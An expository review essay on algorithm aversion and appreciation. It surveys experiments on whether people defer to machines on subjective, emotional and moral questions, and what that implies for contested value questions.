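# Do people resist machine judgment on subjective and moral questions, and would that resistance protect contested values?

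## What deference to a machine is and how it is measured

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to prefer or follow a human over an algorithm that performs equally well or better. Researchers have studied it in hundreds of experiments, most of them since the 2010s, and have repeatedly found that people trust and use machines less when a task seems subjective, emotional or moral. Does that resistance hold for the conversational AI of 2025 and 2026? If so, would it keep people from simply adopting a machine's answer to a contested value question, meaning a moral or political question on which informed people disagree because they weigh values differently?

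The research grew out of a dispute about prediction. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed 20 studies and found that statistical formulas predicted outcomes such as academic performance and parole violations better than human forecasters did. A review of 136 studies in 2000 found that formulas outperformed people by 10% on average, as Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey recount in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015). Many experts and laypeople still preferred human forecasts. Researchers saw this as a harmful mistake, and the word "aversion" still implies that judgment. In experiments on the subject, "algorithm" can mean an average of a few hundred guesses, a statistical model, a computer that participants only read about or, in recent work, a chatbot.

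### Deference, reliance, trust and persuasion

Suppose an office worker discovers that a colleague has been padding expense claims, and asks a chatbot whether to report it. The chatbot says yes and adds that honest staff end up paying for the fraud. The worker reports the colleague.

An observer who sees only this much can record reliance, meaning that the worker's choice followed the advice, but cannot tell why it did. The worker may have found the point about the honest staff convincing, and would have found it just as convincing in a letter from a stranger. This is persuasion by reasons. Or the worker may have acted because the chatbot said so, whatever reason it gave. This is deference, adopting another's judgment because they gave it. The worker may also have meant to report the colleague all along, in which case the advice had no effect. Stated trust is a separate measure and may not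 match reliance, since the same worker might well say in a survey that chatbots should not be trusted much on ethical matters.

Experimenters can partly separate deference from persuasion. If people follow a chatbot's "yes" when it gives no reasons, its reasons cannot have persuaded them, though the answer may have prompted them to think of their own. If the same paragraph changes people's views equally whether it is labeled as coming from an AI or a human, then attributing it to a machine had no additional effect, although people may be deferring to both. The difference matters for value questions because a persuaded person still has a reason they can test and later drop, while someone who defers has an answer that is only as good as the adviser. People may also defer to an algorithm despite contrary knowledge of the situation or their own better judgment, which *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors*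 (2025) calls "over-reliance".

Algorithm appreciation means that people give the same advice more weight when they believe it comes from an algorithm than when they believe it comes from a person. It is usually treated as the opposite of aversion, but it requires no record of performance, whereas aversion, strictly defined, does. Scholars disagree about how strict the definition of aversion should be. In *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity*, Filiz, Judek and colleagues (2023) collected two dozen definitions from earlier papers. Under some of these, any disapproval of an algorithm is aversion. Filiz and colleagues use the term only when people know that the algorithm is better and still refuse it.

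On that strict reading, researchers could not demonstrate algorithm aversion about the padded expenses, because there is no agreed right answer to score advice against. An experiment can show that people prefer a human adviser there, but not that they are wrong to do so.

### What experiments record

The simplest measure of deference is a choice between a human and a machine. Filiz and colleagues asked students to imagine running a business and to choose either an algorithm that succeeds 70% of the time or a human expert who succeeds 60% of the time to carry out a service. Success paid €4, so the algorithm was worth €2.80 on average and the expert €2.40. The researchers counted every choice of the expert as aversion to the algorithm. The success rates stayed the same across scenarios, which ranged from weather forecasts and recipes to brain scans and criminal files. Students chose the human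 more often when the consequences were serious.

Other researchers ask for ratings. A common score for stated trust subtracts a person's trust in an algorithm from their trust in a human at the same task, and a positive result counts as aversion. *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026) applies this score from research on people to language models, whose ratings also showed more trust in humans. For moral decisions, researchers usually use a permissibility rating, which records how acceptable people find it for a given person or machine to make a decision. This measures views about what society should allow, which can differ from how people use machines themselves. Someone can think it wrong for a computer to decide on parole and still ask a chatbot about a colleague.

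For numerical questions there is a finer instrument. Participants make a first estimate, see some advice, and then give a final estimate:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

If someone first guesses 40, sees advice of 60 and settles on 50, the weight on the advice is (50 − 40) ÷ (60 − 40) = 0.5. Ignoring the advice gives 0 and adopting it gives 1. A low weight on a machine's advice is little evidence of resistance to machines, because people also discount advice from other people. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) point out in *Algorithm appreciation* that a person who gets advice from one randomly chosen peer should generally average the two views, a weight of 0.5, yet people typically move only 30–35% of the way. A better test compares the weight people give a machine's advice with the weight they give the same advice from a human.

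The formula does not work properly on a yes-or-no moral question. With "report" coded as 1 and "don't report" as 0, it divides by zero whenever the chatbot agrees with the worker's first answer. If the two disagree, the score can only be 0 or 1, and a 1 is ambiguous because people sometimes change their minds just from being asked again. Researchers therefore need a control group that is asked twice without advice. In an invented example, 30 of 100 people who first say no switch to yes after the chatbot recommends it, and 12 of 100 comparable people switch without advice. The advice then accounts for 18 percentage points, not 30. Giving a third group the same advice labelled as human would show whether it mattered that the advice came from a machine. Alternatively, researchers can skip the first answer, which may commit people to a position, and randomly assign them to advice for or against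 reporting.

How well ratings predict behaviour is unsettled. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* summarises a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of many studies) in which people judged AI and human advice equally good when they were bystanders, but preferred the human advice when they had to decide whether to follow it. Qin and colleagues (2025), in *AI aversion or appreciation?*, pooled 163 studies and also found that people's attitudes were more favourable to AI than their behaviour. By contrast, the statistical output of a third meta-analysis, *Not all AI is created equal* by Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), posted as *Descriptive Statistics*, shows somewhat weaker resistance in behaviour than in other measures, though the difference could easily be chance. So a survey in which people disapprove of AI moral advice is poor evidence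 of whether they will follow it.

### Deciding or advising, side by side or alone

Much also depends on the machine's role. Li, Lai and Wang (2025), in *From Tools to Agents*, distinguish advisory AI, which recommends a decision, from performative AI, which makes the decision and carries it out. They expected people to accept performative AI less because it takes away their control and threatens to replace them. In the office example, a chatbot that tells the worker what it would do is advisory, while compliance software that files the report itself is performative.

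The figures from Zehnle and colleagues fit that expectation. They express each result as Cohen's d, the difference between responses to AI and to humans in units of standard deviation, with negative values where people favoured the human. Across 440 such results the average was −0.21, which is small by convention. For machines with extensive autonomy it was −0.28, and for machines with limited autonomy −0.05, a value indistinguishable from zero. This is a comparison across studies that differ in other ways too, so autonomy may not be the whole cause. Still, about 80% of the results concerned machines with extensive autonomy. The average therefore mostly describes resistance to machines that decide, while a chatbot that someone consults about a colleague only advises. (If nearly everyone follows an adviser, of course, the distinction loses much of its practical meaning.)

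Experimenters also choose whether each participant sees both a human and a machine, which makes the contrast obvious, or only one of them. In the same output, d was −0.38 in studies where each person responded to both and −0.19 in studies where different people responded to each. Qin and colleagues also report more appreciation of AI when each participant saw only one source. Resistance is therefore lower in the one-source design, which is also closer to ordinary use, because people who open a chatbot usually have no human expert answering alongside it.

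### Aversion in 2015, appreciation in 2019

Two papers set the terms of the debate, and their titles appear to contradict each other.

Dietvorst and colleagues ran five studies with samples of between 206 and 1,036 people. In the first, 361 participants played admissions officers for a business school. They read eight facts about each real past applicant, such as test scores and work experience, and forecast how well the applicant had done compared with classmates. A statistical model built on the same kind of data also made forecasts. Participants were first randomly assigned to four groups. One group watched the model make 15 forecasts and saw the true results, another made 15 forecasts of its own with the same feedback, a third did both, and a control group did neither. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their pay for ten further forecasts, at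 $1 for each one close enough to the true result.

The model's forecasts would have earned participants $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for their own. But participants who had seen the model perform, and so had seen it make errors, chose it less often than those who had not. They also had less confidence in it, at 2.49 on a five-point scale in the group that saw only the model, compared with 3.04 in the control group. Seeing their own, larger errors did not significantly reduce participants' confidence in themselves.

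The effect also appeared when participants ranked US states by airline passengers, a task on which people made nearly twice as much error as the model, and when the rival forecaster was another participant. Across the five studies, 83% of those who saw both forecasters perform saw the model outperform the human, yet they were still among the least likely to choose it. The result is solid but not uniform. In one of the smaller studies, the effect was not statistically significant among people who had seen the model outperform the human. Some people also still chose the model after seeing it err. In the largest study, among participants who thought the model was more likely than they were to be perfect, 55% of those who had seen it err bet on it, compared with 63% of those who had not.

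Logg and colleagues instead measured weight on advice, and gave no feedback on accuracy. Their "algorithm" was just an average of earlier participants' answers, so they could show everyone the same number and truthfully describe it as coming either from an algorithm or from other people.

| What participants estimated | Participants | Weight on advice, algorithm label | Weight on advice, human label |
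|---|---|---|---|
| A man's weight from a photograph | 202 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| A song's next position in the US charts | 215 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| How much a stranger would like a possible date | 286 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| The man's weight again, with students | 102 | 0.50 | 0.35 |

Participants gave more weight to advice labeled as coming from an algorithm each time, even when the question was about romantic attraction. When Logg and colleagues showed the dating materials to 119 researchers, mostly recruited through a professional society for the study of judgment, the researchers on average predicted the reverse. The preference persisted when another 52 students could compare the advisers side by side and choose one, with 75% choosing the algorithm. The exception was a group of 70 US national security professionals, who gave little weight to advice from any source and made less accurate forecasts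 than laypeople when the advice came from an algorithm.

Both papers can be right because they tested people under different conditions. Dietvorst and colleagues' 2015 paper tested how people respond after seeing an algorithm make mistakes, while Logg and colleagues tested people who had seen no mistakes. The control groups in the 2015 studies, who had not seen any either, preferred the model or were indifferent. Later work often cites the 2015 paper as proof of a general distrust of algorithms, but as Logg and colleagues note, that goes beyond its findings.

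More of the gap depends on whether the algorithm is compared with another person or with the participant. Using the airline task from 2015 without feedback, Logg and colleagues let 403 people choose whose estimate would set their bonus. 88% chose the algorithm over another participant and 66% chose it over themselves, so part of what looked like dislike of machines was a preference for one's own opinion.

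These findings do not show a general attitude to machines. Zehnle and colleagues found a pooled average of −0.21, but they would expect a new result to fall anywhere from −1.20, a strong preference for humans, to 0.78, a strong preference for AI. Timing and what the machine is compared with explain some of that spread. The task may also explain some of it, and MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025) describes how Qin and colleagues pooled their studies to reconcile the conflicting findings by looking at what the machine was supposed to do. The 2015 and 2019 papers varied the task little. Even in the dating experiment, participants gave a number from 1 to 100 about someone else's taste. Neither paper had participants judge what they themselves ought to do. By 2018 and 2019, other researchers were comparing machines with people on jokes, dating advice and moral decisions.

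## Tasks that seem subjective or emotional

Jokes made a good early test because nobody has a formula for what is funny, but people know whether they laughed, so predictions can be checked. *Making Sense of Recommendations* (Yeomans, Shah and colleagues, 2019) compared a computer recommender system with human recommenders at predicting which jokes a person would find funny. The system did better than strangers, friends and family, but people still preferred to rely on other people.

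This is algorithm aversion, and it is hard to reconcile with the dating experiment by Logg and colleagues, whose participants gave more weight to an algorithm's estimate of how much a stranger would like a possible date. Both tasks are about someone's taste, so taste alone cannot explain why people resisted the algorithm in one and favoured it in the other. "Subjective" has several meanings, and the experiments are hard to compare until we separate those meanings.

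### What "subjective" can mean

Later researchers often start from a definition by Castelo, Bos and Lehmann (2019), in *Let the Machine Decide*, a short account of their own experiments. They call a task objective if it involves "quantifiable and measurable facts", and subjective if it is open to interpretation and rests more on personal opinion or intuition. A task could count as subjective, in this sense or in everyday speech, for any of four reasons:

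- There is no agreed way to check the answer.
- The right answer depends on the tastes of the person it is for.
- People normally do the work by intuition or feeling.
- The question is open to interpretation, so that two careful people may end up answering different questions.

These reasons often occur together, but not always, as four cases show.

| Case | Can anyone check the answer? | Does it depend on personal taste? | Do people do it by intuition or feeling? | Is the question open to interpretation? |
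|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a film | Yes, by watching it | Yes | Usually | Hardly |
| Choosing a partner | Partly, and only after years | Yes, and on the partner's taste too | Usually | Yes: a good match may mean an exciting one or a lasting one |
| Sentencing an offender | Not whether the sentence is just, but whether the offender reoffends | It should not | Partly, though judges must give reasons | Yes: judges differ on what makes a crime serious |
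| Whether assisted dying should be legal | Not the verdict, but some of the factual claims behind it | No | Partly, alongside argument | Yes: people differ on what counts as a free choice |

Whether a film is enjoyable and what the law on assisted dying should be both count as subjective questions, for almost opposite reasons. Viewers are the final authority on whether they enjoyed a film. Two friends can disagree about it without either being mistaken, and a machine with a long record of what each has watched may predict both reactions well. People who disagree about assisted dying usually think the other side is wrong, and whichever side wins, the law will apply to both. A machine might predict someone's view on assisted dying from their past opinions, but the prediction would not settle what the law should be.

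Choosing a partner is closer to choosing a film, except that the feedback is slow and nobody learns how life with the other candidates would have gone. Sentencing involves both predicting whether an offender will commit another crime, which courts can check, and deciding how much punishment the offender deserves, which they can't check in the same way. Lowens's *Accuracy Is Not Enough* uses a similar example, pre-trial detention, which is the decision whether to hold a defendant in custody until trial. It attributes algorithm aversion to a perceived mismatch between the task and what an algorithm can do. On that account, someone who sees a detention hearing purely as a forecast could accept an accurate algorithm, but someone who thinks the hearing also calls for mercy would object however accurate the algorithm was.

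### How people rate whole lists of tasks

Castelo and colleagues gave people a list of 26 tasks and compared how much they trusted a qualified human and "an algorithm" with each one. They also ranked the tasks by how objective people thought they were. Piloting a plane and diagnosing a disease came near the top, while recommending a gift, a romantic partner, a film and music came at the bottom. People trusted the human more on 20 of the 26 tasks (77%), according to *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, which reuses the list. The exceptions included weather forecasts, data analysis, directions and stock market predictions, all tasks that people associate with computers.

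The ratings fit the idea that people prefer humans for subjective tasks, but a task's seeming objective is evidently not enough to make people trust an algorithm with it. Even if all six exceptions fell in the more objective half of the list, people still trusted the human more on at least seven of those 13 tasks. Castelo and colleagues also say that people trust algorithms less when mistakes have serious consequences, and more when they have used them before. Film recommendation illustrates the effect of familiarity. People rated it near the bottom for objectivity, yet Castelo and colleagues give Netflix as an example of an algorithm that people are happy to rely on.

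A recent survey makes it possible to separate objectivity from risk. In March 2025, Michel and Siegrist (2026), in *The Influence of Different Types of Trust, Perceived Objectivity, and Perceived Risk*, asked 923 adults in German-speaking Switzerland about 17 tasks, building on the 2019 list. Participants rated each task from completely subjective (0) to completely objective (100). They then read a short definition of AI and said how much of the task a human or an AI should do, from all human (0) to all AI (100). Finally, they rated the risk if something went wrong. Six of the tasks show the pattern:

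| Task | Perceived objectivity | Perceived risk | Preferred AI involvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making a weather forecast | 63 | 41 | 62 |
| Delivering a court judgment | 63 | 71 | 22 |
| Grading a high-school maths exam | 69 | 42 | 49 |
| Grading a high-school essay | 51 | 44 | 33 |
| Making a medical diagnosis | 65 | 72 | 33 |
| Composing a song | 33 | 25 | 33 |

The two grading tasks come close to a controlled comparison because participants thought mistakes were about equally risky in both. They rated grading the essay 17 points less objective and wanted 16 points less AI involvement in it. Risk matters just as much. Participants rated a court judgment exactly as objective as a weather forecast, but wanted 40 points less AI involvement in the judgment. They wanted the same modest amount of AI involvement in composing songs and diagnosing illness, presumably for different reasons, since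 songs seem a matter of taste and a wrong diagnosis can be fatal.

Michel and Siegrist used a regression to estimate the influence of each rating while holding the other constant. Participants preferred 0.8 standard deviations more AI involvement for tasks one standard deviation higher in objectivity, and 0.7 less for tasks one standard deviation higher in risk. Together the two ratings accounted for half of the variation between tasks. (The paper's abstract reverses the direction for objectivity.) Without the adjustment for risk, the published averages give a correlation between objectivity and preferred AI involvement of only about 0.36, which could easily be chance with 17 tasks. The correlation is this weak because participants tended to see objective tasks as risky too, and the two perceptions have opposite effects. So the 2019 pattern reappeared in 2025, but differences in perceived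 risk can hide it.

In the survey, Michel and Siegrist's measures of trust explained 25% of the variation between people in how much AI they wanted for most tasks, but only 6% for songs and novels, the two tasks that participants placed on the subjective side of the scale. Even so, they conclude that trust has a similar effect on both kinds of task, which they find surprising. People can judge a song for themselves and stop listening if they dislike it, whereas most patients cannot judge a diagnosis and have to trust whoever makes it, so one would expect trust to matter more for the diagnosis. If that reasoning is right, people have the least need to defer to anyone on matters of taste. Assisted dying differs from both cases, because a voter cannot test a law by seeing whether it is enjoyable, and there is no expert whose past verdicts have proved correct.

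### The dating advertisements

Ratings of imagined machines may not predict what people do, so Castelo and colleagues also ran four Facebook advertisements, described in Boston University's *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion* (2020). Each showed either a human or an algorithm offering either dating or financial advice. For dating advice, 2.1% of people clicked on the human, about four times the 0.5% who clicked on the algorithm. For financial advice, 1.8% clicked on the human and 1.6% on the algorithm.

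Most participants in the 2019 studies came from Facebook. In their abstract, Castelo and colleagues report over 56,000 participants in two online field studies and just over 1,400 in four laboratory studies conducted online. But the Facebook comparisons were probably not randomized experiments in the usual sense, because of how the platform delivers advertisements.

Braun and Schwartz (2024), in *Where A-B Testing Goes Wrong*, explain why tests that compare online ads can mislead. When an advertiser compares two ads, the platform randomly splits the audience so that each user is eligible to see only one of them. Within each half, its targeting system then shows the ad to the users who seem most likely to respond to that particular ad. The two ads therefore reach different kinds of people, and the advertiser cannot tell how different because it receives only totals. Advertisers cannot switch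 off this targeting, even for a test. Braun and Schwartz call the pattern divergent delivery and show that it can distort the size of a difference between ads or even reverse it.

An invented example shows how this could affect the dating result. Suppose keen users click on 3% of the dating ads they see and indifferent users click on 0.3%, whether the adviser is a human or an algorithm. If two-thirds of the people who saw the human ad were keen, but only 7% of those who saw the algorithm ad were, the click rates would be 2.1% and 0.5%. These match the published rates, although no one in the example is averse to algorithms.

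With two such groups, divergent delivery could explain the whole gap only if keen users were at least four times as common in the human ad's audience as in the other ad's, whatever the groups' click rates. It could more easily explain part of the gap, but nobody can say how much without information that Facebook did not give advertisers.

The problem goes well beyond this one study. Cornil, Boegershausen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Persistent Mischaracterization of Google and Facebook A/B Tests*, reviewed 133 published studies that used the platforms' testing tools and found that most were wrongly described as randomized experiments. The practice had not become less common over time. Burtch, Moakler and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments*, are more optimistic. They conclude that advertisers can reduce the imbalance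 enough to compare ads meaningfully, depending on how they set up the campaign.

A matchmaking company that only wanted to know which ad would attract more clicks on Facebook could still use the dating result, since the American Marketing Association's *Can You Trust Your Ad Data* (2025) advises advertisers with that goal to keep using the tools. But the click rates cannot show that the word "algorithm" put people off. The smaller laboratory studies provide better evidence on that question, because Castelo and colleagues could vary the description of a task while keeping the task the same. A click is also a weak sign of reliance, since someone may click on a dating algorithm out of curiosity and ignore everything it recommends.

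A newer study of the same two subjects, finance and dating, found little aversion to algorithms in either (Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen, 2024, as reported in Antoniou, 2025, *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*). The fourfold difference on Facebook is therefore a poor guide to how strongly people resist algorithmic dating advice in general.

### Work that calls for feeling

Castelo and colleagues observe that people link objective tasks with "cognitive" abilities and subjective tasks with "emotional" ones. But emotional tasks aren't always subjective. Comforting a grieving friend is emotional work, yet the friend will usually know whether it went well or badly.

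Waytz and Norton (2014) studied emotion directly in *Botsourcing and Outsourcing*, which reports six experiments about robots taking over human jobs. People were more uncomfortable about losing jobs that require emotion than jobs that require thought. They were also more comfortable with a robot doing a job when it was described as needing thought rather than feeling, and more willing to accept robots in emotional jobs if the robots seemed able to convey emotion. The last result suggests that mind perception matters, meaning how much thinking and feeling people attribute to something. However, participants were reporting how comfortable they were with imagined robot workers, years before chatbots could hold a convincing conversation, and were not deciding whether to take a machine's advice.

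In *Artificial Intelligence in Utilitarian vs. Hedonic Contexts*, Longoni and Cian (2022) compared product recommendations from AI with those from humans. People preferred the AI when practical qualities mattered most and the human when pleasure mattered most. Longoni and Cian trace this to a common belief that AI is better than people at judging what is useful but worse at judging what is enjoyable.

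They also found two exceptions. When a recommendation had to match a person's unique preferences, people preferred the human even for a practical purpose. This suggests that dependence on personal taste causes some resistance even when pleasure and emotion aren't involved. And when a human and an AI made the recommendation together, the resistance to AI for pleasurable products disappeared. People seem to have accepted the machine's involvement as long as a human could supply what they thought it lacked.

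More recent experiments use real chatbot output. In *AI can help people feel heard, but an AI label diminishes this impact*, Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) had people describe a situation they were dealing with and receive a reply. The researchers separately varied who wrote the reply and who participants were told had written it. Replies written by AI made people feel more heard than replies written by humans, but believing that a reply came from AI made them feel less heard.

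Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025) isolated the effect of the label in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*. In nine studies with 6,282 participants, people described emotional situations and received AI-generated responses, some of them labelled as human. Participants rated the responses labelled as human as more empathic and supportive, and felt better after reading them. The difference came mainly from responses that expressed shared feeling and care. Ratings also fell when participants merely suspected that a supposedly human responder had used AI. This is the strongest evidence in the section that a label can matter, because the samples are large, the AI is modern, and participants read a finished answer instead of imagining one.

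Good writing can outweigh the AI label, at least for onlookers. In *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025), people who judged replies to someone else's troubles rated AI replies as more compassionate than human ones, including those of trained crisis responders, even when they knew which replies came from AI. This is compatible with the findings of Rubin and colleagues, who compared the same kind of text under two labels, because this study compared different texts from different sources. The evaluators were also not seeking comfort themselves, and someone in distress may care more about whether a person is really responding.

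That concern is reasonable, and it limits what these experiments imply about value questions. Part of what people want from a sympathetic message is a person's sympathy, which may be missing if a machine wrote it. By contrast, whether an argument about assisted dying is sound does not depend on who wrote it. A reader might have other reasons to care about the author, such as suspicion of the company behind the chatbot, but the absence of human warmth does not weaken the argument. The lower ratings for comforting messages labelled as machine-written therefore do not show that people would discount an answer to a moral or political question with the same label.

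### Where the difference disappears

Antoniou's experiment starts from a model of why the task should matter at all. Someone evaluates an answer and knows whether it came from a human or an algorithm. The person's bias in favour of the human is:

bias = [p ÷ (p + s)] × (believed human ability − believed algorithm ability) + (dislike of using the algorithm − dislike of using the human)

Here p is how firm the evaluator's expectations are before reading the answer, and s is how easily the evaluator can judge the answer's quality from reading it. If p and s are both 1, the believed difference in ability counts at half strength. If the answer is much easier to check and s rises to 9, the difference counts at a tenth. Dislike counts in full in both cases. So if people resist algorithms on subjective questions because they expect poor answers, the resistance should shrink when answers are easy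 to check, but it should stay the same if they simply dislike dealing with a machine.

To test this, Antoniou recruited 349 people in the UK in March 2025. Each judged whether five answers to economic questions were correct, and earned £0.50 for every accurate judgment. Half saw questions with clear mathematical answers, and half saw questions that called for judgment or concerned policy. Antoniou attributed the same answers to economists, to AI chatbots or to nobody.

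The label made no detectable difference. The gap between answers attributed to humans and to AI was well within what chance would produce on both the subjective questions (p = 0.42) and the objective ones (p = 0.75), and it was not significantly larger for the subjective questions (p = 0.44). Participants accepted more answers to the subjective questions than to the objective ones, regardless of the label.

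This is useful evidence against a large, universal effect, but the study could have missed a modest aversion. Only 67 people judged subjective answers labelled as human, and 68 judged the same answers labelled as AI. Groups of that size can reliably detect only differences of about half a standard deviation or more, which is over twice the average resistance of 0.21 that Zehnle and colleagues found across hundreds of results. For the objective questions, Antoniou tested whether the two labels were equivalent and concluded that they were, but the test allowed for a difference of up to three-quarters of an answer out of five.

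The larger problem is that the experiment counted questions as subjective because they were open to interpretation and hard to check on the spot, even though every question had one correct answer. Antoniou's source for the questions had validated those answers by a 70% consensus among academic economists. Participants earned money by agreeing with the profession, so the payments gave them no reason to consult their own values. Whether a policy would raise rents is subjective in this sense, but the experiment did not test questions that depend on taste or values, such as whether the policy would be fair to tenants.

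Word puzzles are another exception. In the Remote Associates Test, a person sees three words and looks for a fourth that goes with all of them. For "cottage", "Swiss" and "cake", the answer is "cheese". People often feel that the answer simply comes to them, so *Human preferences toward algorithmic advice in a word association task* anticipated some aversion to algorithmic advice. The experiment instead found consistent algorithm appreciation, which shows that people do not always resist a machine on tasks that seem to rely on intuition. The paper suggests that the puzzles may be more analytical than they look. They also have answers that anyone can recognise as right once they see them, and this may matter more than how people arrive at them.

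Experience with a particular machine can also override the general pattern. *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT* (2025) asked university students how much they trusted the chatbot for different tasks. They trusted it more for coding than for problem-solving, explaining things or finding references, and more for summarising than for finding references or entertainment. A ranking by objectivity would not predict the lower trust in references, because it is easy to check whether an article exists. But chatbots had become notorious for inventing references, and the students may well have known this. Regular users can judge a chatbot by the mistakes they have seen it make, while people asked about "an algorithm" have to rely on general ideas about machines.

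The evidence for the task effect is strongest for the preferences people state when they know little more than the name of a task. Those preferences have held from the 2019 ratings to the 2025 Swiss survey, provided that risk is taken into account. The effect is less reliable once people have an actual answer to evaluate. Antoniou found no sign of it, and the word puzzles produced the opposite. Comfort is the main exception, since people in distress marked down good messages even after reading them in full, but part of what they wanted was a human source.

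Neither the 26 tasks from 2019 nor the 17 Swiss tasks include a contested value question, such as whether assisted dying should be legal. The closest is the court judgment, for which 24% of participants in the Swiss survey wanted no AI involvement at all, the highest share for any task. Perceived subjectivity is very unlikely to be the reason, since participants on average considered judging as objective as forecasting the weather. A court judgment can send someone to prison, and people may object to a machine having that power even if they think the law gives a clear answer.

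## Aversion to machines making moral decisions

In *People are averse to machines making moral decisions*, Bigman and Gray (2018) found that online participants from the United States and Canada considered it less acceptable for a machine than for a human to make decisions about parole, driving, surgery and drone strikes. Later papers often cite this as evidence that people reject machines in moral matters. The gap in acceptability is large and appeared repeatedly, but it is much less clear whether morality causes it.

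### What makes a decision "moral"

Bigman and Gray chose difficult life-and-death dilemmas. In their surgery scenario, a car has hit a child, Jason, who will probably be paralysed for life. An operation could repair his spine but has a 5% chance of killing him, and nobody can reach his parents. The decision is moral because of what it could do to Jason, but it need not be subjective, since people in the Swiss survey considered medical diagnosis a fairly objective task.

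Jason's case contains a contested value question, because two loving parents could disagree about whether avoiding paralysis is worth a 5% risk of death. But Bigman and Gray asked participants who may decide, not whether to operate. Who may decide is a separate question from whose advice people follow, and no machine tried to change participants' minds.

Other researchers use the word "moral" more broadly. Gogoll and Uhl (2018), in *Rage against the machine*, count a task as moral if it affects third parties, so even arithmetic qualifies when someone else receives the earnings. Chugunova and Luhan (2022), in *Ruled by robots*, treat dividing income between people as a moral decision because what counts as fair depends on the observer's ideals. Dividing income is the task in this section closest to a contested value question.

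### Who may decide

In most of the studies, each participant read about either a human or a machine decider and then rated three statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree): that it was appropriate for the decider to make such decisions, that it should be the one to make them, and that it should be forbidden from making them. Bigman and Gray reversed the last score and averaged the three into a permissibility rating.

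| Decision | What participants knew about the result | Human | Machine | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life-and-death choices while driving | Nothing | 4.33 | 2.80 | 1.53 |
| Parole | Nothing | 3.42 | 1.80 | 1.62 |
| Jason's surgery | He dies | 2.81 | 1.91 | 0.90 |
| Drone strike on a terrorist | It misses and kills four children | 2.97 | 1.69 | 1.28 |
| The same strike, with no mention of compassion | It misses and kills four children | 2.77 | 1.65 | 1.12 |
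| Drone strike | Half read that it failed, half that it succeeded | 3.53 | 1.90 | 1.63 |
| Jason's surgery | He recovers fully | 3.43 | 2.71 | 0.72 |
| Jason's surgery | Only the decider's success rate | 2.94 | 2.49 | 0.45 |

People might object to machines only because they expect them to decide badly, so Bigman and Gray specified results. The gap remained when the machine and the human made the same choice with the same result, even a good one. A successful drone strike raised the ratings of both, and the gap did not differ significantly between success and failure. This rules out the simplest explanation based on competence, but not every such explanation, because the statements were about "these decisions" in general. A participant could think that the machine got lucky with Jason and would do worse with the next child.

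The size of the gap is also weak evidence of whether people reject the machine outright. The driving program scored 2.80, close to the midpoint of the scale, and the gap was wide mainly because people were very comfortable with a human driver. The parole supercomputer scored 1.80, which is a real rejection, but the scenario put it at a disadvantage. Participants read that the decision depends partly on the prisoner's remorse and the emotional testimony of victims, and they compared a lone supercomputer with a committee of legal experts, mental health experts and community representatives. Some may have preferred a committee to any single decider.

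All the machines were fictional. The description of CompNet, the parole computer, included a photograph of a supercomputer and a sentence about CompNet's use in government. HealthComp, which decided about Jason, was an "autonomous statistics-based computer system". In some studies participants also read that the machine totally lacked emotional compassion, while the human had plenty. Bigman and Gray repeated the drone study without those descriptions, and the gap shrank only from 1.28 to 1.12, so the wording was not the main cause of the gap. However, none of these machines explained its decision or answered questions, as a chatbot would.

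### Thinking and feeling

Bigman and Gray themselves attribute this aversion to mind perception, the way people see agency and experience in others. Agency is the capacity to think, plan and carry out intentions, and experience is the capacity to feel, including pain and fear. Bigman and Gray argue that people expect whoever makes a moral decision to have both: agency to understand what a choice will lead to, and experience to feel for those it may hurt. People blame children less than adults for the harm they do because they see children as having less agency.

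On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated the parole committee 3.88 for agency (the capacity to think) and 3.70 for experience (the capacity to feel). They rated the computer, CompNet, 2.73 and 1.20, although its description did not mention feelings. So they thought the computer could think to some extent but feel almost nothing.

To see whether these perceptions could account for the gap in permissibility, Bigman and Gray used mediation analysis. This splits a difference between two groups into the part that goes along with some third measurement and the part left over. The repeated drone study shows how it works. Participants rated the human officer, Colonel Jones, 1.14 points higher than CompNet on agency and 1.97 points higher on experience. The published coefficients imply that, among people judging the same decider, permissibility was about 0.368 points higher for each extra point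 of agency and 0.274 points higher for each extra point of experience. So:

agency: 1.14 × 0.368 = 0.42
experience: 1.97 × 0.274 = 0.54
left over: 1.12 − 0.42 − 0.54 = 0.16

Perceived mind accounts for all but 0.16 points of the gap, and that remainder could be chance. In the parole study, however, 0.64 points remained after accounting for both agency and experience, well beyond chance. In the scenario where Jason recovered, agency made a clear contribution but experience did not.

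The arithmetic cannot show that people object to machines because they see less mind in them. Bigman and Gray randomly assigned people to read about a human or a machine, but did not randomly vary how much mind people saw in it. People who are relaxed about computers may rate a computer's mind higher and also be happier for it to decide, without one opinion causing the other. Objecting to a decision could also lead people to see less mind in whoever made it. In the drone study with two outcomes, participants attributed more mind to the decider when the strike succeeded (2.89) than when it killed children (2.56). Success may suggest better planning, but the ratings may also partly reflect how people feel about what was done.

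In Study 8, Bigman and Gray attempted a better test by changing perceived mind directly. Participants heard a recording of HealthComp, which either spoke in a flat computer voice and said it had no emotions, or spoke expressively and said it could feel. The expressive version raised perceived experience from 1.14 to 1.95. Permissibility went from 2.29 to 2.43, a difference that could easily be chance. According to the mediation analysis, the increase in perceived agency and experience raised permissibility by 0.56 points, but something else about the voice lowered it by 0.42. Bigman and Gray suspect that people find an emotional machine eerie. Another possibility is that the 0.56 was not a causal effect. Either way, participants still thought the expressive HealthComp could feel very little, so the study doesn't show how they would treat a machine they believed had feelings.

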